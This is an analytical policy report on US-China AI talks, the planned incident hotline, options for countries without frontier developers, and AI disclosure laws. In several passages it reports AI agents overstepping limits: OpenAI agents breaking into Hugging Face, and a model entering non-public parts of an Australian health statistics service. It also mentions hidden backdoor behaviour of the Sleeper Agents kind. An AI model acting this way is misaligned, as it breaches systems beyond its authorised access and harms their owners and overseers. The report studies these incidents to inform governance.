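Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the US and Chinese governments set up a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, from the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, took this phrase to exclude AI and advanced chips. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful and thought the meeting had helped bring AI into the two countries' strategic talks.

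AI became a central topic when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for machines that outperform people. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the same two arrangements but calls the subject artificial intelligence.

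The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected "the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In November, Washington would again announce an agreement that Beijing did not fully confirm, this time over something more important than a name.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who negotiate finance and trade for the United States and China, also lead the dialogue on AI. According to the Chinese commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, they held a first session during trade talks in September. Their leadership helps because they meet often and can speak for their presidents. But neither runs an agency that tests models or commands military forces, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks.

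The governments also wanted different things from the dialogue. Before the summit, Trump wrote that both he and China wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke in Washington of keeping AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). A month later, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported.

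Bessent's aims were more practical. He mentioned agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, much the same dangers that Bremmer and Suleyman proposed as common ground in 2023. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

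### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing two rather different promises, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

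A promise that a human will launch every operation is much weaker than a promise that humans will be involved in every decision. A general who ordered an attack by a thousand drones that choose their own targets would keep the first promise but break the second each time a drone chose a target.

The Chinese account is more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. He could equally have meant weapons or chatbots. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. The agreement therefore rests on one American official's description, which makes it weaker than the 2024 statement even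 though it would cover far more. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this position with Xi's. Back in Washington a day later, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us", though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. The two remarks are compatible if he objects to rules that many countries write together but doesn't mind a bargain with one strong rival. Other countries would then have to live with guardrails chosen by the United States and China.

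The US and Chinese militaries held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and their naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to discuss dangerous encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two sides are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, though disagreements inside the US administration have slowed it. On 1 December the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said Washington sought "strategic stability" with China while still insisting on a favourable balance of power in the region. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

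### When to call, who answers and what happens next

The United States and China have not made public what would trigger a warning through their AI channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, raised this issue the day after the White House announced the channel. Nearly two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that public documents still did not define a reportable incident or specify who would staff the line and what either side had to do after an alert.

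Specialists have suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that one likely trigger was an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo's trigger would warn officials earlier but produce more messages, many about incidents that turned out to be harmless, while some messages under Chan's would arrive only after serious harm had occurred.

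His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is useful, but officials may not know at first which they are facing. A government has good reason to report an accident quickly if silence would make it look like an attack. A government that had attacked would either say nothing or call the attack an accident.

A government also can't tell another about an incident it doesn't know about. Triolo says that both countries would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. But even a company may not know that its own systems caused an incident. In July 2026, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July and says that the company found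 on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had attacked a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might have gone a week without knowing who was responsible, and Washington could not have told it.

Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing safety institutes. Engineers could judge an incident quickly, but they could not order a military commander to hold back. Sisson wants anything that involves the control of nuclear weapons to reach both leaders fast, so the channel would need a way for the engineers to reach the presidents at any time.

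The hardest political question is what happens after an alert. China might want Washington to make a company switch off its agents everywhere or hand over records of what they did. Because those records could reveal how an unreleased model works, sharing them involves the same trade-off between transparency and security that makes states refuse inspections. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect this kind of information. They could start by promising only to confirm that an incident has happened, say whether it is continuing, and name an official who will stay on the line.

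The channel also leaves out every other country. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The September agreement would not require the United States to warn Australia, its ally, about a case like this.

### What older agreements can teach

The broadest evidence on treaties is discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Agreements on trade and finance generally achieved their aims, but those on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects mostly did not. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to improve the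 results.

The US-China promises look weak by this standard because they contain no enforcement. But a promise to warn a rival differs from most of the treaties in the review. A government that has lost control of an AI agent usually wants the other side to know that the incident wasn't an attack, whereas a government that signs a human rights treaty may prefer to go on mistreating its opponents. Averages also hide successes, and researchers struggle to measure the wars that a security agreement may have prevented. The finding is stronger evidence against anything like a pacing treaty, because each side would be tempted to cheat.

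The Moscow-Washington hotline is a closer match. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, officials in Washington took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador later recalled that his embassy gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963, and it opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave translators time and made careless remarks by leaders less likely.

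The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in the Middle East war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. He used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to help the ship, not join the war. Nobody can show that the Soviet Union would have reacted badly otherwise, but the message removed an obvious chance of misunderstanding.

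Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing and why, but an American president might not know what his or her country's AI agents were doing in a Chinese network, or why. The United States and the Soviet Union also staffed both ends of the hotline and tested it constantly, whereas China has sometimes not answered American calls. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, the US ambassador could not get senior Chinese officers to take his calls. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused a call from the American defence secretary. The hotline's history supports having a channel, provided that both governments also agree to answer it.

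The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how unequal countries can agree to give something up. It limited chemicals, used mainly in refrigerators and spray cans, that were destroying the ozone layer. Poorer countries objected that the rich had caused most of the damage and were now asking them to forgo cheap refrigeration. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members created a fund to pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every UN member eventually ratified the treaty, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

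Scientists could detect breaches of the Montreal Protocol by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that the air contained more CFC-11, a banned chemical, than it should have. Others traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

Most of these advantages are missing for AI. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals with substitutes, and military leaders did not see refrigerants as a route to global dominance. Scientists can sample the air over the Pacific without anyone's permission, but they can't detect a secret training run that way. The treatment of weaker countries does carry over. Negotiators overcame those countries' fear of a freeze by offering money, extra time and substitutes. Similarly, a country that had to give up building its own frontier model could reasonably ask for guaranteed access to someone else's.

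### Whether it will take a disaster

Sceptics think that rivals will agree on very little until something terrible happens. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggests that September's results may be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on, because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expects deadly AI mistakes in war to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

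The hotline partly supports them. The economist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, both urged a direct line before 1962, but the two governments agreed to one only after they had nearly gone to war. Small channels are also easy to cut. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled several military dialogues and suspended talks on climate change, where the two countries had a clear common interest.

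Those who favour small steps reply that governments can accept them without first settling who leads in AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". Sisson expects no breakthrough but thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to start talking regularly before they need to. Officials who have regularly discussed minor incidents are more likely to believe each other about a major one.

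The sceptics are probably right about limits on development, because such limits would affect who wins and neither government has moved towards them. They are less convincing about warnings. Washington and Beijing agreed on the nuclear statement in 2024 without a disaster, and on the incident channel ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which was alarming but killed nobody. The timing doesn't prove that the attack caused the agreement, but it suggests that a near miss can be enough to prompt one.

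The two governments could test the channel with little effort by exchanging reports on an incident that is already public, such as the Hugging Face attack, and timing each other's replies.

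## What states without leading developers can do

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing excludes every other country, as does most of the bargaining over chips. Those countries can try to depend less on the two host states, or give the host states more reason to treat them well. Much of the literature calls the richer ones "middle powers", a term with no agreed definition, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes. Kenya and Kazakhstan face similar choices with much less money.

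### Building national compute and models

Sovereign AI is a country's ability to govern its important AI systems under its own law, with enough control over data, compute, models and safety measures to operate them itself. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), which uses roughly this definition, treats it as a matter of degree, from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign suppliers. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) proposes measuring it with two fractions, the shares of a country's compute and of its frontier models that are under national control. A country that owned half the compute it used but had no frontier model of its own would score 0.5 and 0.

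*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the size of several national programmes. India is spending more than 103 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion) on compute, models and training. South Korea plans to install over 260,000 Nvidia chips, and France has €109 billion in investment commitments. These figures measure different things, and government budgets are much firmer than investment commitments.

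A country that builds its own compute narrows the capability gap, but it also needs people who can use it. In Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026), Spring Fu, of an AI university in Abu Dhabi, considers talent the harder problem, because a government can buy chips much faster than it can train engineers.

Critics object that sovereign AI often still runs on foreign chips. For example, the Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate it with Nvidia's chips. Although the machines will be in the UAE, much of the practical control over them will be American.

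Even so, owning chips gives a country more protection than renting a model. When Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June, users lost access the same day. If Washington blocked chip sales to South Korea, the chips already installed would keep working for years, though Korea would gradually fall behind and might struggle to get repairs. Korea would therefore have time to negotiate or find another supplier. The protection is much weaker if an American company operates the data centre and can lock the host country out.

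### Relying on open-weight models

A state can run an open-weight model for far less than it would cost to train one. The download is usually free, and a ministry needs only enough machines to serve its own users. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, so running one reduces the asymmetry of authority. It also narrows the capability gap to a few months, which is how far open models typically trail the best closed ones.

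Several countries already do this. In September the Saudi company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese developer's open model, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. France has its own open-weight developer, Mistral, whose October 2026 model outperformed some advanced Chinese models.

But Saudi Arabia can't make a Chinese developer publish its next model. Users of open weights have more control over the model than a paying customer does, but they still know little about how the developer trained it and could miss hidden behaviour like that in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment.

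*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". If the premium is small, a country can do well by adopting open models quickly, and an expensive national model would add little. If the premium is large and progress is fast, the United States has the incentive and the capacity to restrict access to the best systems. Open models would then keep a hospital's records system running but might not protect it from attackers with much better AI.

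### Pooling compute and money

Countries can share costs that none of them could pay alone. Tom Reed reports an estimate by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. If twenty countries split this equally, each would pay over $6 billion a year.

Nobody has pooled anything close to that. Europe's joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, brings together the EU and 38 participating countries. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is at least €8.2 billion, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Sovereign AI Will Run Faster on Shared Compute*. That is roughly €1.2 billion a year, about 1 percent of the $125 billion a year in Leicht's estimate, and much of it pays for machines that scientists use for other work. EuroHPC shows that governments can own computers together and open them to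 outside users, but not that they could agree on where to build a single frontier developer, who would run it and who would go first when demand exceeds supply.

AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* suggests that European countries look for extra capacity in the Gulf. This would make them less dependent on any one supplier but expose them to new risks. For example, Amazon's cloud business has decided not to restore one of its three sites in the Emirates after Iranian strikes damaged it.

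### What 67 million hours of computing would cost

TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* reports that when Britain's Sovereign AI Fund offered compute to start-ups, it received over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU hours (one chip running for an hour) in total. Suppose a mid-sized country wants that much computing every year. It could build a national cluster, buy a share of one with its neighbours, or sign a contract with an American developer that guarantees computing time and access to the developer's best model.

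The unit prices are assumptions. Each chip costs $50,000 to buy and install, lasts four years and costs $5,000 a year to run, so the country pays $17,500 per chip per year. The national cluster is busy 60 percent of the time. The shared one is busy 80 percent of the time because the partners need it at different moments. The American developer charges $3 an hour.

| Option | Chips needed | Cost per year | If the United States cuts off supply |
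|---|---|---|---|
| National cluster | 12,750 | $223 million | Installed chips keep running |
| Share of a pooled cluster | 9,560 | $167 million | Installed chips keep running if the partners still share |
| Guaranteed access contract | None | $201 million | Service can stop at once |

The cost of a cluster depends heavily on how much of the time its chips are in use. One analysis of corporate cloud clusters found that chips were busy only about 5 percent of the time on average. At that rate the national cluster would need over 150,000 chips and cost $2.7 billion a year.

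The contract is the only option that provides a frontier model, but its price could rise. Early in 2026, rents for Nvidia's latest chips rose by nearly half in two months, and CoreWeave, a large provider, raised its minimum contract length from one year to three. Without a fixed price, a similar rise would increase the bill from $201 million to about $300 million. The TechRadar and Entrepreneur Middle East articles both come from companies that sell shared computing, and those companies had reason to stress high rents and idle chips.

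A developer's guarantee also can't override an order from the developer's government. If such an order cut off a country's access to the model, the country could get its money back but not its access.

A mixture would probably suit most countries best. If the government ran a tenth of the work, such as hospital systems and tax collection, on its own chips with an open-weight model, it would need about 1,275 chips, at $22 million a year. Buying the remaining hours under the contract would cost $181 million, bringing the total to $203 million. At these prices, protecting the most essential services adds only about $2 million to the cost of relying on the contract for everything, though a small cluster may cost more per chip than a large one.

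### The network of national institutes

Countries can also share the work of testing models, which costs far less than training them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, has ten members, including the EU and only one African country, Kenya. The network could narrow the information gap between developers and governments that can't afford a large testing programme.

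*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the network's three published joint tests. In the second, in February 2025, Kenya annotated models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. It found, for example, that models gave partial instructions for harmful acts despite adding disclaimers.

Kenya did more in the third test, in July 2025, when it wrote 10 of the 79 fraud tasks, on risks such as phishing and impersonation. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two models acted as agents in English and eight other languages, and how human annotators and two other models judged whether the agents had helped with fraud or leaked sensitive information. Singapore ran the tests on its own platform and led the analysis of this part, while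 Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity.

The network gave Kenyan staff experience, co-author credit and a way to include local risks in an international test. But Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. The models used as judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so they were less useful to Kenya than to most members.

Lack of money doesn't fully explain this division of work. Canada has no documented model runs either, and Singapore is a small country that leads exercises. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. Some useful tests also need little compute. Sunbird AI in Uganda used only about 20 GPU hours for a speech recognition study, paid for by a foundation grant.

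AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guide to good practice for outside evaluators in July 2026. Canada's institute published advice on what evaluators should disclose, and France's on what to test first when resources are short. An institute in Nairobi can use this advice, but it still needs access to the models. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access and lead at least one part of a joint test. Direct access would let Kenya repeat its fraud tests when a developer releases a new model, instead of waiting for the next joint test.

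### Using market access to set rules abroad

A state with a large market can impose rules on companies based elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread without a treaty. A company that wants European customers has to follow EU rules, and if a separate version for other markets would be expensive, it follows them everywhere. Other governments may then copy the rules.

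The EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, had mixed results outside Europe. Microsoft and Facebook both obeyed it in Europe. Microsoft also extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide, but Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from terms under Irish law to terms under American law so that the EU law would not cover them.

For AI, the effect is likely to be strongest for rules about how developers train and test models. Once a developer has tested a model for Europe, the results also apply to the same model in Brazil. Rules about what a product may do are easier to confine to one market, because a company can switch off a feature in Europe or not sell there. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming models that process images as well as text from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Europeans may therefore get some products late or not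 at all because of their rules.

The EU has some authority over foreign developers because it controls access to its market and can fine them. It can make them disclose information, but this authority does not give the EU the ability to build comparable AI systems of its own. Kenya could pass a law with the same requirements, but most developers would lose little by leaving its market.

Smaller states would have more influence if they acted together. In autumn 2026, 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Norway and Finland led the group, which included Singapore and the United Arab Emirates but not Britain. So far the signatories have only issued a statement, but they would put real pressure on developers if they all made the same tests a condition of sale.

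### Chokepoints in the supply chain

Some non-host states control things the host states need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory that goes with them. Winter-Levy and his colleagues argue that such a position is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable when AI threatens other countries most. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that countries specialise in one part of the supply chain. Few can do so quickly. Taiwan, for example, began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

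A state that controls a chokepoint will find it hard to use against an ally. ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives Washington a legal basis for restricting their sale, and the Netherlands limited its exports to China largely under American pressure. Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons, which it needs far more than access to a model, and it could lose them if it withheld chips to get that access. TSMC is also building factories in Arizona, which will gradually make the United States less dependent on Taiwan.

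A chip supplier such as Taiwan or South Korea can benefit without making an open threat, because Washington has to consider what would happen to its own chip supply if it treated that country badly. This shifts the balance of authority toward the supplier, even if it has no frontier model.

### Swing states and strategic ambiguity

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) examines what Tran calls technological swing states, countries with enough technology and diplomatic freedom to matter to both the United States and China but without the power to force rules on others. South Korea's position in the chip industry is one of its three cases.

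Tran argues that countries without leading developers can profit from uncertainty. Even a model's developers can't fully explain its outputs, and neither great power can reliably check what the other's AI can do. Governments therefore rely more on audits, certificates and disclosure procedures, and a country gains influence if both powers trust it to run them. A country can also stay ambiguous about which side it will join, which gives both a reason to court it. Tran examines the three cases with process tracing, which checks whether the proposed cause operated at each step in a sequence of events. Tran also uses ideas from network theory to describe each country's position, but does not measure it.

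South Korea delayed and hedged when the United States tightened controls on chipmaking equipment in 2022 and 2023. It is an American ally, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. It negotiated waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories without a separate licence each time. In mid-2025 the United States signalled that it might revoke the waivers.

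Singapore worked with different partners on different subjects. Much of the region's data passes through its cables and data centres. It first published a framework for governing AI in 2019, and companies elsewhere have used it as a template. India used its role as host of the 2023 G20 summit to shift the focus of negotiations from security towards development and inclusion, and later agreements used similar language.

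The Korean case is the best evidence that this can work, because the waivers protected factories worth billions of dollars. But the waivers probably resulted more from Samsung's importance than from the opacity of AI models. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule as a success, though the Trump administration dropped that rule without enforcing it. India's influence over the wording of declarations did little to reduce its dependence on foreign models. All three countries already had considerable influence, so the study can't show how often ambiguity fails. Tran does not claim to offer a complete causal theory.

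### Bargaining between the two host states

Kazakhstan has gone further than most countries in dealing with both the United States and China. In June 2026 its AI minister visited Washington to join Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. Kazakhstan has minerals and cheap electricity, and has signed a data-centre investment deal that involves Nvidia and is worth up to $10 billion. Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to Kazakh officials cited by Business Standard.

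Indonesia has joined the Chinese organisation and wants to work with both powers. Singapore says it is considering membership. Hedging can attract money and give a country a second supplier, which weakens threats from the first, but it gives the country little say over what either supplier builds.

The US State Department has warned that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while they take a substantive part in rival initiatives. If Washington enforces this, Kazakhstan may have to choose between Pax Silica and those initiatives. Countries with neither minerals nor a useful industry have even less bargaining power.

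Forethought, a research organisation, suggests a more drastic form of hedging, in which countries such as Britain and Japan would support the United States against China but be willing to change sides if Washington denied them adequate access to frontier AI. They might then sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought concedes that this is far outside current politics. The threat would also be hard to believe, because Japan could hardly give up American military protection to punish Washington for withholding a model.

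### Access or income in return for restraint

Under a benefit-sharing agreement, a host state would offer other countries part of what AI produces, and in return those countries could promise to follow safety rules or not to develop dangerous systems. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing resources such as compute, access to models, and income from AI. Its definition also covers sharing outside such bargains, since a donor might want to reduce poverty or help a country develop its own technology.

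China has already given grants or loans for projects that use AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to the research group AidData. These projects may help the recipients, but they also increase China's influence. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful country could use benefit sharing to pressure weaker ones. A hospital that depends on a free foreign model, for example, is vulnerable to threats to withdraw it.

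Promises of access face the same commitment problem as promises between rivals. Suppose the United States gains 10 a year from the machines and chips its allies supply, and loses 4 in advantage by letting them use its best model. It then has good reason to keep its promise. If it later makes most of those goods at home, the allies' supplies might be worth only 3, while the advantage of keeping the model to itself might grow to 8. The United States would then gain 5 a year by breaking the promise, and its allies would have much less to threaten it with. Forethought similarly warns that these countries lose bargaining power the longer they wait.

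How much a country can rely on a benefit depends on its form. A country that has already received chips, open weights or shares in an AI company keeps them even if the host state changes its policy, though the shares would be worth little if the host state seized them. Access through a developer's servers and yearly payments can end at any time. Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the June order.

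Commercial interest offers some protection. Forethought hopes that much of AI's economic value will arise outside the United States, because AI has to work with factories, expert knowledge and customers that are mostly in other countries. American companies would then want to keep selling abroad, which gives them a reason to oppose restrictions. This did not stop their government from imposing restrictions in June.

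Forethought suggests giving allies switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke its word, as a guarantee that would hold even if the gap between them and the United States were very wide. This might deter a betrayal, but a false alarm or a stolen code could be disastrous. Forethought also proposes training superintelligence to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. It notes that the United States might have to give up military and political control permanently to make this binding, and that other countries would find it very hard to verify. Neither proposal is a realistic basis for an agreement soon.

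The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a sobering precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and to negotiate disarmament. Many countries did receive help with reactors and medicine, which required little sacrifice from the nuclear powers, but more than half a century later those powers have not disarmed.

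### Whether wider access is dangerous

Every plan to spread AI more evenly could also spread dangerous capabilities. A model that helps a Kenyan bank find flaws in its software might also help a criminal find them. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing could intensify competition between developers. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that extra teams make a race more dangerous.

The objection applies much more to some proposals than to others. Sharing profits from AI, for example, doesn't give anyone a cyber weapon. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and with AI applications for development goals, which carry little risk. If a country uses a powerful model on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse and block it. But the developer can also cut off access, so this arrangement, though the safest form of access, makes the country most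 dependent on the developer.

Withholding models also has dangers. Leicht argues in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that these countries need access to the best foreign defences to be safe from AI-powered threats. If criminals can already use a capable open model, denying a better one to a hospital's security team may leave the hospital worse protected.

Open weights are the hardest case, because a developer can't recall them or monitor how people use them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a model's weights unless tests show that the model adds substantially to what attackers can already do. For models that do, developers would offer only monitored access, with notice periods and a right of appeal for the countries that rely on it. Those countries would need some part in the testing, since otherwise they would have to take the developer's word that a model was too dangerous to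 release openly.

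## What developers disclose and whether disclosure changes their conduct

Disclosure rules require developers to put some of what they know in writing, so that other people can more easily check their claims and hold them to what they wrote. Whether this changes what developers do depends on who reads the documents and what those readers can do in response.

### From information to conduct

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared disclosure rules in many fields, from car safety to campaign finance, in their book *Full Disclosure* (2007). They found that a rule works only if someone able to act on the disclosed information notices it, understands it and makes a different decision because of it, and the organisation that disclosed it changes its conduct in response.

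The best-known example is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles, where from 1998 restaurants had to display a letter grade from their latest inspection near the entrance, so diners could avoid those with poor grades. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose after the grades appeared and that customers' spending depended more on hygiene. They also estimated that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20 percent.

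The estimate about illness has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so admissions would have fallen anyway. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. The grades still seem to have changed how restaurants and diners behaved, but there is no good evidence that they made anyone healthier.

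Factories in the United States have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals since the late 1980s, and reported releases fell by nearly half over the following decade. James Hamilton (1995) found that companies in the first public list lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day it came out. Later research found that the companies with the largest losses cut their reported releases more than their competitors did. But the companies supplied the figures themselves, and other pollution rules were tightening at the same time. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with data from government air monitors and found that the large reductions companies claimed for lead and nitric acid did not match the measurements.

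Disclosure can also do harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgeons and hospitals. Surgeons can improve their published records by operating better or by refusing the sickest patients. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in these states with those elsewhere and concluded that surgeons had shifted operations towards healthier people. Sicker patients ended up with worse health and higher costs.

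AI disclosure can fail at every step. A developer may decide that silence is cheaper. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a company that reveals its training data risks copyright and privacy claims, while breaking California's law on training data costs at most $2,500 per violation. If the developer publishes, few readers can judge a long technical document as easily as a diner reads a letter grade on a restaurant door. A hospital that understands the document may have no comparable model to switch to. The developer may also respond by changing what it measures or promises, as the surgeons changed whom they treated.

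### Who must report what to whom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the main duties. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must review the framework every year. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a report on the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

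The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company that promises little therefore has few commitments to keep, but the state can sue it for making a false statement about following its own framework.

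This approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the approach by arguing that governments know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules yet. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and requires them to supply evidence for better rules later. Some contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the reports.

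Much of that evidence goes only to officials. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the state can share them with the legislature, the federal government and other agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The summaries about internal models are also confidential. The state will publish annual reports starting in 2027. Some of this secrecy keeps useful details from attackers, but a hospital choosing between two developers can't find out which has had more incidents.

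The rules on internal models matter because developers use their strongest models before anyone outside can. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge of them. Companies would publish some of this information and report the rest privately to regulators, because publishing it all would also help thieves or competitors.

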